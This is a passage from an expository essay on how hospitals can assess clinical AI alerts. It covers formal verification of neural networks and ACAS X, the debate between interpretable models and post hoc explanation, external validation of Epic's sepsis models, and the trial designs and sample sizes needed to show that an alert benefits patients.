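| Removing neurons that are nearly always on or nearly always off | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 seconds |
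| Penalty on neurons that small changes could switch | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 seconds |

In total, accuracy fell by half a percentage point and solving became about 6,000 times faster, though the first row comes from 100 images with an hour allowed for each, and the other rows from 10,000 images with two minutes each. The times also leave out four to ten seconds of preparation per image for the last two networks, so the final improvement matters less in practice than it seems to.

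The last penalty reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. When each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, the penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The attack program failed to fool the network trained without the penalty on 31.28% of images, and the one trained with it on 26.78%. The true robust share was therefore between 7% and 31% without the penalty and between 20% and 27% with it, so the penalty narrowed the range but may not have made the network more robust.

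Certified training goes further by putting the bounds into the training objective. One current method, MTL-IBP, minimises

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{ver}}$ is the error in the worst case that the intervals allow and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error on the worst input that an attack found. A larger $\alpha$ generally makes more answers provable and fewer correct. Surprisingly, loose interval bounds currently give better results in training than tighter ones.

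*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained this way. TinyImageNet is a harder set of photographs in 200 classes.

| Photographs and permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps in 255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
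| CIFAR-10, 8 steps in 255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step in 255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Networks trained only for accuracy score above 95% on CIFAR-10. Training a network to be certifiable therefore still lowers its ordinary accuracy by more than ten percentage points for changes too small to see, and by nearly forty for slightly larger ones. In the first of these tests, a wider network had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%, and the test could not determine whether it was robust on another 14.33% of images. It could therefore be robust on as many as 74.6% of images, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower network, so it is unclear which is more robust.

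Researchers have usually reported one setting per method, so a method can appear better only because its developers chose a different balance between the two kinds of accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the main methods across the whole range of balances and found that recent advances were much smaller than earlier work had claimed, especially for larger changes to the input. No method was best throughout.

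In two other papers, a network learns from a "teacher" network that resists attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports better ordinary accuracy with roughly the same robustness in the 8-step test. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) claims the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks. In its comparison, the earlier method averages 1.69 points higher in ordinary accuracy but 3.52 points lower in certified accuracy, so developers still have to choose between them.

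These drawbacks were found with images that have thousands of inputs, and they may not carry over to an alert with a few dozen. Finding out would require training the alert both ways, which the vendor could do during design but a hospital with only the finished model could not.

### How good are the proof tools?

Every year, research groups run their verification tools on the same problems in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 24 sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

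The share of problems settled depends heavily on the problems, and a network's size alone is a poor guide to what a tool can prove. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 problems taken from certified networks like those above, but 36 of the 60 were chosen because the verifier had taken more than 100 seconds on them or failed to settle them. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those allowed only a single pixel to change.

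A verifier is also software and can be wrong. In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples because anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, while a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a violation.

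On one set of 200 problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all of them, whereas α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT had given ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The set excluded nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so the competition could not show whether ACT's result was an advance or a mistake. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an assessor who receives a "proof" of an alert's robustness should ask which tool produced it and whether a second tool gives the same result.

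Rounding is a further problem because many tools reason about exact numbers, while a computer running the network rounds at every step. An output very close to a limit can therefore fall on either side of it. The 2026 organisers let a counterexample disprove another tool's proof only if it violated the property without any tolerance when run on one fixed version of the software. The hospital would likewise need to check the version it runs.

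### Checking the advice of ACAS X

The ACAS X collision-avoidance systems, the planned successors to TCAS II, are a good example of proof applied to a product of optimisation. Their designers described an encounter between two aircraft as a set of states, such as the difference in height, the vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft pass. They gave a near collision a very high cost and gave small costs to disturbing the pilots or changing the advice. A computer then worked backwards from the end of the encounter to calculate the expected cost $Q$ of each piece of advice $a$ in each state $s$:

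$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $C$ is the immediate cost and $P$ is the probability of moving to the next state $s'$. The results go into a table, and in flight the equipment looks up the current state and gives the advice with the lowest cost. The advice is good on average under the assumed probabilities, but no particular piece of advice is guaranteed to be safe, because the calculation balances a small risk of collision against the nuisance of extra warnings. The table is far too large for anyone to read and check.

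Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues wrote the missing safety property afterwards, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They worked out when following a given piece of advice would avoid one, assuming that the pilot responds with a stated acceleration and the other aircraft keeps flying straight. They confirmed the result with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

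A simplified calculation shows what such a condition looks like. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height and one crew is told to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, which is $v = 25$ feet a second. If they accelerate upwards at $a = 8$ feet per second squared, a quarter of gravity, then after reaching their climbing speed they have gained

$$vt - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

feet after $t$ seconds. This exceeds 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds, or 10.6 if the crew take five seconds to react. Advice given later than that is unsafe. If the other aircraft is already climbing at 25 feet a second, the same advice is unsafe however early it comes, because the first aircraft never catches up to climb above it.

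Jeannin and colleagues compared their conditions with the version of the ACAS X table then under development. They found states in which the recommended advice could lead to a near collision even if the crew followed it and the other aircraft flew straight on. Some of these conflicts may not be faults, because the equipment can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later, and the team later extended the proof to follow-up advice. But each conflict gave the designers a specific encounter to examine before any airliner carried the system. Because the proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight on, it does not cover a crew manoeuvring against its own equipment's advice, as happened over Überlingen.

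ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its table took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totalling less than three megabytes, to imitate it. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for these networks. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is a property over a region because it covers every combination of speed, distance and angle within stated limits.

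Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186, with less than two minutes allowed for each problem. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. A failure is not always dangerous, because some of the properties concern an aircraft that is still far away. The competition organisers also included 50 new problems on whether the output of ACAS Xu networks moves in only one direction as an input changes. All 50 had counterexamples, but the competition report does not yet describe how the problems were chosen.

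Researchers could prove things about ACAS X and ACAS Xu after the fact because near collision has an exact definition, the physics of flight is well understood, and a few numbers describe an encounter. They could also see the whole table and every weight in the networks. They did not need to know the designers' reasons, and the systems did not have to be designed with proof in mind. The invented hospital might get the weights from its vendor, but it has no comparable definition of deterioration and no equations that predict how a patient will respond to treatment.

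Even for aircraft, the properties checked for ACAS Xu each concern a single piece of advice. The aircraft then moves, which changes the network's next inputs, and a safe flight depends on the whole sequence of advice. Some tools can analyse a network together with the system it controls, but they need a model of that system. For a deterioration alert, this would be a model of the ward, including what the nurses do.

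A maintenance aid that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition is closer to ordinary decision support. It estimates how long an aircraft component will last so that staff can schedule repairs. The properties to be checked are that the estimate tolerates sensor errors, moves in the right direction when a reading changes, and stays within an expected range under given conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 properties holding and 17 failing. Clinicians can also specify which way a prediction should move when an input changes. Vallon and colleagues built such requirements into the prostate cancer model, which removed the need to search for violations later and did not lower its AUROC.

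### Models that people can read

A model is also easier to check if people can read it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for building such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She criticized post hoc explanation, in which a second method describes what an unreadable model appears to be doing. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods of this kind, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output.

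Rudin's main objection is that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it. One that matches on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell which group a patient falls into. A readable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and past offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. She expects such cases to be common. Where many different models perform equally well, as D'Amour and colleagues found for neural networks, a readable one may well be among them.

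The evidence from deterioration alerts is mixed. NEWS, which a nurse can calculate on paper, ranked patients less well than eCART but did better than Epic's index on warning time and false alarms. Neither comparison properly tests Rudin's claim, because NEWS is a committee's score, not the best readable model that someone could train on the same records. The case for readable models is weaker for images and other raw signals, because single pixels mean little to a reader.

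Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in 2019 that medicine does not hold its other tools to this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because it worked, before anyone knew how. In his view, evidence that a system is accurate and reliable in use matters more than whether anyone can understand how it reaches its results. His objection is strong where there is good evidence about outcomes. The invented hospital has none yet, and a readable model would at least let its doctors look for obvious mistakes before any patient is exposed to them.

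People who inspect a model can still miss its faults. The clinicians in the prostate cancer study could miss small differences between two models' explanations, and even a fully readable model can predict the wrong thing. If the score that Obermeyer's team examined had been a three-line formula for future cost, it would still have disadvantaged Black patients, although a reader would have been more likely to ask why it predicted cost.

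Readable rules do let a program check some things that people overlook. The small programming language in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* is part of a tool for finding potentially harmful genetic variants. The tool passes each variant through a fixed sequence of rules, and the first rule that applies decides the outcome. In the paper's example, the rules reduce 5.6 million variants to 55. For one of the 55, the tool's record shows that a third inheritance rule selected it after eleven filters and two earlier inheritance rules did not apply. This record gives the actual reason for the selection, whereas LIME or SHAP would estimate which inputs mattered.

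Every piece of evidence also has labels for its purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and how researchers obtained it. Constraints specify which kinds of evidence each rule may use. For example, a rule may be required to use facts about a single variant. If someone edits it to use a measure of the whole gene instead, the check fails before the tool processes any data. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the rule.

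A deterioration alert could have a similar constraint, for example that rules may use a test's result but not the fact that a doctor ordered it. This would stop the alert from learning that doctors are already worried. But the check relies on correct labels, and it does not show that the rules are medically correct. One of the genetic rules rejects variants found in 1% or more of the population, and the check would still pass if someone had typed 10%. The language also cannot express how values change over time, which most clinicians would want in a deterioration alert. So far, the developers have demonstrated the language on a public benchmark, not on patients in a clinic.

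### What the proof does not cover

A proof holds only for the property as written, which may be narrower than the property people wanted. One set of competition problems concerns small networks that classify sentences, including questions put to medical chatbots. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The researchers reworded sentences without changing their meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The network classified every point in the box correctly in 418 of 1,080 cases.

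Even those 418 proofs cover only the points inside a box, which may not match the real wordings of a question. A new wording could fall outside the box, where nothing has been proved, and a failure may involve a point inside it that no real sentence produces. The claim that the box is a good stand-in for "every way of asking this question" needs a separate argument based on ordinary evidence.

Most of the harms that worry the hospital are even harder to state formally. "The nurse had too little time to act" depends on staffing that night, and "the warning was unnecessary" depends on what would have happened without it. The central requirement, to miss no more than 5% of deteriorating patients, cannot be written as a property over a region of inputs either, because that would take a formula for which patients will deteriorate. If doctors had such a formula, they would not need the alert. The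 hospital could usefully prove that the alert always warns when blood pressure falls below a fixed value, but it would still have to count the deteriorating patients the alert misses.

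## Can clinical results stand in for knowledge of the design?

The hospital has to count the patients the alert misses, no matter how much anyone proves about its weights. Some doctors and philosophers think that measuring patient outcomes well enough is all anyone needs. They see little point in asking how the developers chose their data if patients on wards with the alert do better than similar patients on wards without it.

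### The case for judging by results

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using the output of a system whose workings nobody can inspect, provided the system has passed medicine's tests for the safety and reliability of drugs and devices. Its supporters extend London's argument about aspirin. They argue that if randomised trials could justify using drugs that nobody could explain, an equally strict trial should justify using such a system.

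The argument is strong because of what random assignment does. Suppose a lottery decides which of the hospital's patients have the alert switched on. Chance then spreads everything else that affects recovery across both groups, including things nobody has thought of. If $Y$ is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, the effect of the alert is

$$\Delta = E[Y \mid \text{alert on}] - E[Y \mid \text{alert silent}],$$

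and nothing about the model's design appears in it. The trial also picks up problems that no review of the design would find, such as nurses who mute the messages.

Knowing how a treatment works can even mislead doctors. In the 1980s they gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack. The physiological reasoning looked sound, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of the drugs raised the death rate.

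Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, make a similar case to regulators. They want independent bodies to test high-risk systems before and after release, because the reliability of outputs is easier to check than explanations are. They also warn of a "white box paradox", in which an explanation makes people trust a wrong recommendation. But they don't want validation to excuse secrecy, and would still require explanations where these are affordable and useful.

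### Why users ask for reasons

Holm himself defends the opposing Explanation View, which holds that a clinician must be able to learn why the system gave a particular output. He bases this view on shared decision-making, the principle that doctor and patient weigh the options together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, a system ranks removal of both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it predicts better results from this operation than from a less drastic one. She may care a great deal about things the system doesn't take into account, but without that explanation she has little to weigh them against. Holm accepts that in other cases a doctor may defer to a system simply because it has a good record.

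A heat map offered as an explanation marks the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model's output, but not what the model found there. A doctor will probably assume it found whatever the doctor would have looked for. Rudin objects that explanations of this kind must be partly wrong. Holm replies that the ideal gas law is also a simplification and still explains how gases behave. But physicists have checked the gas law against real gases and know where it fails, and Holm agrees that explanation methods have yet to meet that standard. Until they do, a hospital that relies on explanations has to validate them as well as the system.

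Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, wants both a trial in clinical use and an approximate explanation, with more explanation when the stakes are higher. In her example, a Danish hospital uses an opaque program to score knee arthritis when deciding which patients need a scan, and a mistake does limited harm.

By that standard, the deterioration alert needs less explaining than the breast cancer system. A nurse who receives the alert can go to the patient and confirm or dismiss it within minutes from her own observations, but nobody can check a recommendation for surgery that way. An explanation would still save the nurse time by pointing to the abnormal result.

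Both views leave out most of what the hospital doesn't know. A perfect explanation of one warning would not reveal which patients the developers dropped from the training data, or whether test records had leaked into it. Whether good results can make up for not knowing these things is a separate question, and the best-documented case is a sepsis alert.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital, using scores calculated every 15 minutes for 27,697 adults across 38,455 stays. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

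At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It caught a third of the patients with sepsis, and about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues also counted the patients whom the model caught and the doctors had not treated in time. There were 183, or one for about every 38 flagged stays. That figure reflects the model's benefit to a hospital more closely than the AUROC does, because an alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics adds nothing.

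Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUROCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened. Epic had measured how well the model recognised sepsis that doctors had already recognised, though Singh did not think its analysis contained an error. A hospital could learn from the Michigan results that the model performed badly there, but it needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis to understand why Epic's figure was so much better.

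A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were taken. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. The model seems to have drawn much of its information from doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

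### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees. Its developers trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis (a suspected infection with signs of failing organs), and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

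Three independent evaluations of the model appeared in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use at four American health systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it silently across nine hospitals around Boston. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training at three more. The table gives each study's results per hospital visit, with sepsis defined by a form of Sepsis-3.

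| Evaluation | Visits | Trained locally? | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60%, by choice of threshold | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version performed better than the original at all four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, where the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers moved the comparison back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

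The per-visit figures still overstate its performance. In the Boston study, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and it is easy to rank someone with sepsis above most of them. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The AUROC also depends on the definition of sepsis. The same scores gave 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

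Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study of four health systems left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model flagged 60% of the remaining 70%, it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Tuttle and colleagues show how much the unit of counting can change the result. Evaluations per visit usually take the highest score a patient reached, and for patients with sepsis, this study took it from the eight hours before onset. False alarms earlier in those patients' stays therefore disappear. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm about them. When the researchers instead checked at every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight, the AUROC fell from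 0.86 to 0.62. The number of false alerts for each true one is

$$\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}},$$

where PPV is the positive predictive value. It rose from about 6 to 24.

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. In the preprint, silencing them for eight hours lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, probably because false alarms suppressed later useful alerts. A hospital that follows this advice should test the alert with silencing on.

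The three studies measured accuracy, not whether patients did better. Accuracy results are much weaker evidence than the drug trials that supporters of the Validation View have in mind.

### How far an alert resembles a drug

A drug company may not know why its tablet works, but it knows exactly what the tablet contains and must make every batch to the same specification. The regulator checks the manufacturing as well as the trial. "Black box" is therefore a poor description of a licensed drug, because its composition and manufacture are fully documented even when its mechanism is unknown.

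Epic's second version has no single composition, because each of the four health systems had retrained it on its own patients. The researchers therefore evaluated four models under one name. The Boston hospitals also had to match each input to an equivalent in their own records, and another hospital might choose different equivalents. A trial at one site, even a successful one, would test only that site's model.

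The alert threshold is the closest equivalent to a drug's dose. To flag 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Doctors also adjust drug doses for some patients, but drug trials give them a tested range to start from.

Like drugs, alerts can work differently in different populations, and hospitals also differ in how they record what they do. The revised model ranked patients best where most sepsis began in the emergency department. At Emory, 72% of cases began there and the AUROC was 0.90, while at Michigan 39% did and the AUROC was 0.82. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites sensitivities from 10% to 100% across the many sepsis alerts that emergency departments have tried, a range too wide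 to predict a new hospital's result.

Software also changes after the trial. A vendor can replace a model overnight, whereas a company that altered a drug's molecule would have a new drug. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two releases of Transpara, a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Version 1.7, the older one, was tested in a large Swedish trial, MASAI, in which two radiologists read the scans that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest. On past scans from Norway, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%.

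Under the Swedish rules, the update would have roughly halved the share of these cancers that only one radiologist saw. This is probably an improvement, but the two versions did equally well on cancers that were found between screenings, each giving the top score to about 45% of them. The trial did not test how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

The analogy is weakest on the last point. Once a patient has swallowed a tablet, it works the same way whatever the nurse thinks of it, but an alert does nothing until someone responds. Suppose the hospital's alert flags 200 deteriorating patients a year whom nurses had not yet noticed, and a prompt response saves one in ten of them. If nurses respond to a share $r$ of those warnings, the alert saves

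$$200 \times r \times 0.1$$

lives a year. That comes to 16 if they respond to 80% of the warnings and 4 if they respond to 20%, with identical software. A trial measures the whole product and can't show which factor would change on another ward.

Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, to standard care or to care with a sepsis flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days under standard care.

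The flag came from Epic's warning system, and the trial took place in 2019, when only the original version existed. A model that ranked patients poorly at Michigan therefore seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Case Western Reserve University that other researchers had tested the score in isolation, which was not how a hospital would use it. His objection is reasonable, but the pharmacist's message may account for much of the benefit, and the trial did not separate its effect from the flag's. MetroHealth's patients may also be easier to rank, since the revised model later had its highest AUROC there.

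*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, in Healthcare IT News, adds that the trial ended early because the new workflow was doing so well. Trials stopped early for that reason tend to exaggerate the benefit.

Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes a study of the same product in another emergency department, based on past records, also from 2019. The model did not change how soon patients with sepsis got antibiotics. The study was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the Cleveland trial, but its result is what one would expect if the benefit depends on the response.

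An alert helps less where staff are already fast. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports that in one such hospital, in Thailand, a different alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but cut the median wait only from 50 minutes to 46.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that when clinicians acted within three hours on alerts from a system called TREWS, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. The comparison was not randomised, and clinicians chose which alerts to act on. They may have responded faster to patients with obvious, treatable infections, who would have done better anyway. Researchers adjust for such differences as well as they can, but only randomisation deals with the ones they have not recorded.

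The drug analogy supports requiring randomised trials, but it does not show that a trial makes design records unnecessary. A drug trial remains useful for decades because the manufacturer can show that today's tablet is the same as the one tested. Showing the same for an alert requires a record of its version, local training, inputs, threshold and agreed response.

### A diagnostic test with its limits set in advance

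The diagnostic system IDx-DR has come much closer to the conditions of a drug trial. It examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Its makers designed it for ordinary doctors' offices, where nobody is trained to read such images. In 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published its pivotal trial, which was meant to support approval.

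Researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States. The developers froze the software beforehand. Local staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after brief training, and specialists at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The team decided in advance that the system had to reach a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) of 82.5% for retinopathy that was more than mild.

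Among the 819 people with analysable results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The system could produce a result for 96.1% of patients. The measured sensitivity passed the 85% threshold, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could have been slightly below 85%. The FDA authorised the system that April.

The regulator could conclude that this version, with the specified camera and in this kind of clinic, finds most people who need to see an eye specialist. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The system would refer 87 of them and miss 13, and would refer about 84 people without it. Roughly half of the referrals would be correct, and fewer than 2% of the people it cleared would have the disease. The trial did not show that fewer people went blind, because that depends on whether patients keep their appointments and what treatment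 they get.

IDx-DR gives a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images, so it is not a decision-support system in the sense used for the hospital alert. This makes it easier to validate, because no doctor can overrule a correct result or be misled by a wrong one, and the accuracy of the software is the accuracy of the diagnosis. However, a clinician might have caught one of the 13 patients missed in the trial. The trial also had a good test oracle, because retinopathy is visible on the day and stays there while specialists grade it. Sepsis is harder to judge because it develops over hours, researchers disagree on its definition, and treatment changes the course of the illness. The trial is a good model for fixing pass marks in advance and freezing the software, but it is not a precedent for approving an alert on its accuracy alone.

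### Testing the person and the tool together

When a clinician makes the decision with a tool's help, their separate accuracies do not determine how well they will do together. Suppose a program reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, a radiologist reads 80 correctly, and they are never both wrong. They then agree on 70 scans, all correctly, and disagree on the other 30, where the program is right on 20 and the radiologist on 10. If the radiologist defers to the program on exactly those 20, the pair get all 100 right. If the radiologist defers only on the 10 where the program is wrong, they get 70, which is worse than either alone. Only an experiment that tests the two together can show where in that range they fall.

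*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes such an experiment with chest X-rays and 227 radiologists. The program ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did. Yet seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight, the reverse of automation bias. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the program's prediction was confident, while uncertain predictions made the readings worse. A team that had tested only the software would have expected a large improvement.

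Pooled results are more encouraging. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combines 23 studies of clinicians who assessed scans for cancer. Without AI, they found 66% of cancers and correctly cleared 82% of people without cancer. With AI, the figures were 79% and 87%. According to the review, the overall difference was not statistically significant, and the studies varied widely. Many experiments of this kind take place away from the clinic. Of the 67 diagnostic studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) that compared people working alone with people using AI, 42 had clinicians read a set of cases both with and without the tool. Clinicians may read differently when they know their answers won't affect any patient.

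MASAI avoided that problem by running inside Sweden's national breast-screening programme. It randomly assigned women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to the arrangement in which Transpara's score determined whether one or two would read the scan. Its designers set out to show that the new arrangement was no worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in an interim analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

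The later results were clearer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people, against 5.0 without it, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of cancers that appear between screenings, which the earlier scan may have missed. That number was 12% lower with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial did meet its aim of showing that the rate was no worse with AI.

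MASAI tested a combination of radiologists, software and a rule for dividing the work between them, so its result applies to that combination as a whole. The trial did not test the same software in a clinic where one radiologist reads every scan.

### What a good or bad result permits

Rejecting a tool takes the least evidence. Michigan's 2,552 patients with sepsis were enough to estimate the original model's sensitivity there at between about 31% and 35%. A hospital with similar patients that needed to catch 80% of cases could have rejected the model on that figure without seeing its code. A single study like this also refutes any claim that the model works well everywhere. It does not show that the model is useless, and the Cleveland trial suggests that it is not, so anyone rejecting a claim about the model has to specify which one.

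Approving one version for one setting takes more. If the managers of the invented hospital want to know whether their alert saves lives, they can work out how many patients a trial needs. For a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the death rates without and with the alert. Suppose 2% of patients die in hospital and the alert would lower that to 1.8%, which is 100 lives a year. The trial then needs about 73,000 patients in each group, or nearly three years of admissions. If the alert would save only the 16 lives of the earlier example, it needs about six million patients in total, and at 50,000 admissions a year that would take 119 years.

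Assigning whole wards instead of individual patients keeps the same nurse from working both with and without the alert, but the trial then needs even more patients. This is because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, for reasons such as its staffing. If $\rho$ measures that similarity, $k$ wards provide at most as much information as $k/\rho$ independent patients, however long the trial runs. With ten wards in each group and a $\rho$ of 0.001, the limit is 10,000 patients per group, far below the 73,000 needed, so the hospital would have to recruit other hospitals.

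This is why trials of alerts usually measure a more immediate outcome, such as the time to antibiotics, for which MetroHealth needed only 598 patients. The inference from faster treatment to fewer deaths then relies on other research. Dutta and colleagues cite findings that each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. The hospital could likewise measure how soon a doctor sees a deteriorating patient. It would learn whether the alert speeds up care on its own wards, which may well be enough to decide whether to keep the alert.

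Supporting a general claim, such as that deterioration alerts save lives, takes trials of several products in several kinds of hospital. A manager with a new product still has to argue that it resembles the ones that passed. Part of that argument is about patients and staff, whom the hospital can study itself. The rest depends on which inputs the model uses, whose data its developers trained it on and what they have changed since, and trials of other products can't provide that information.

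## Can safety be added around a system that is already built?

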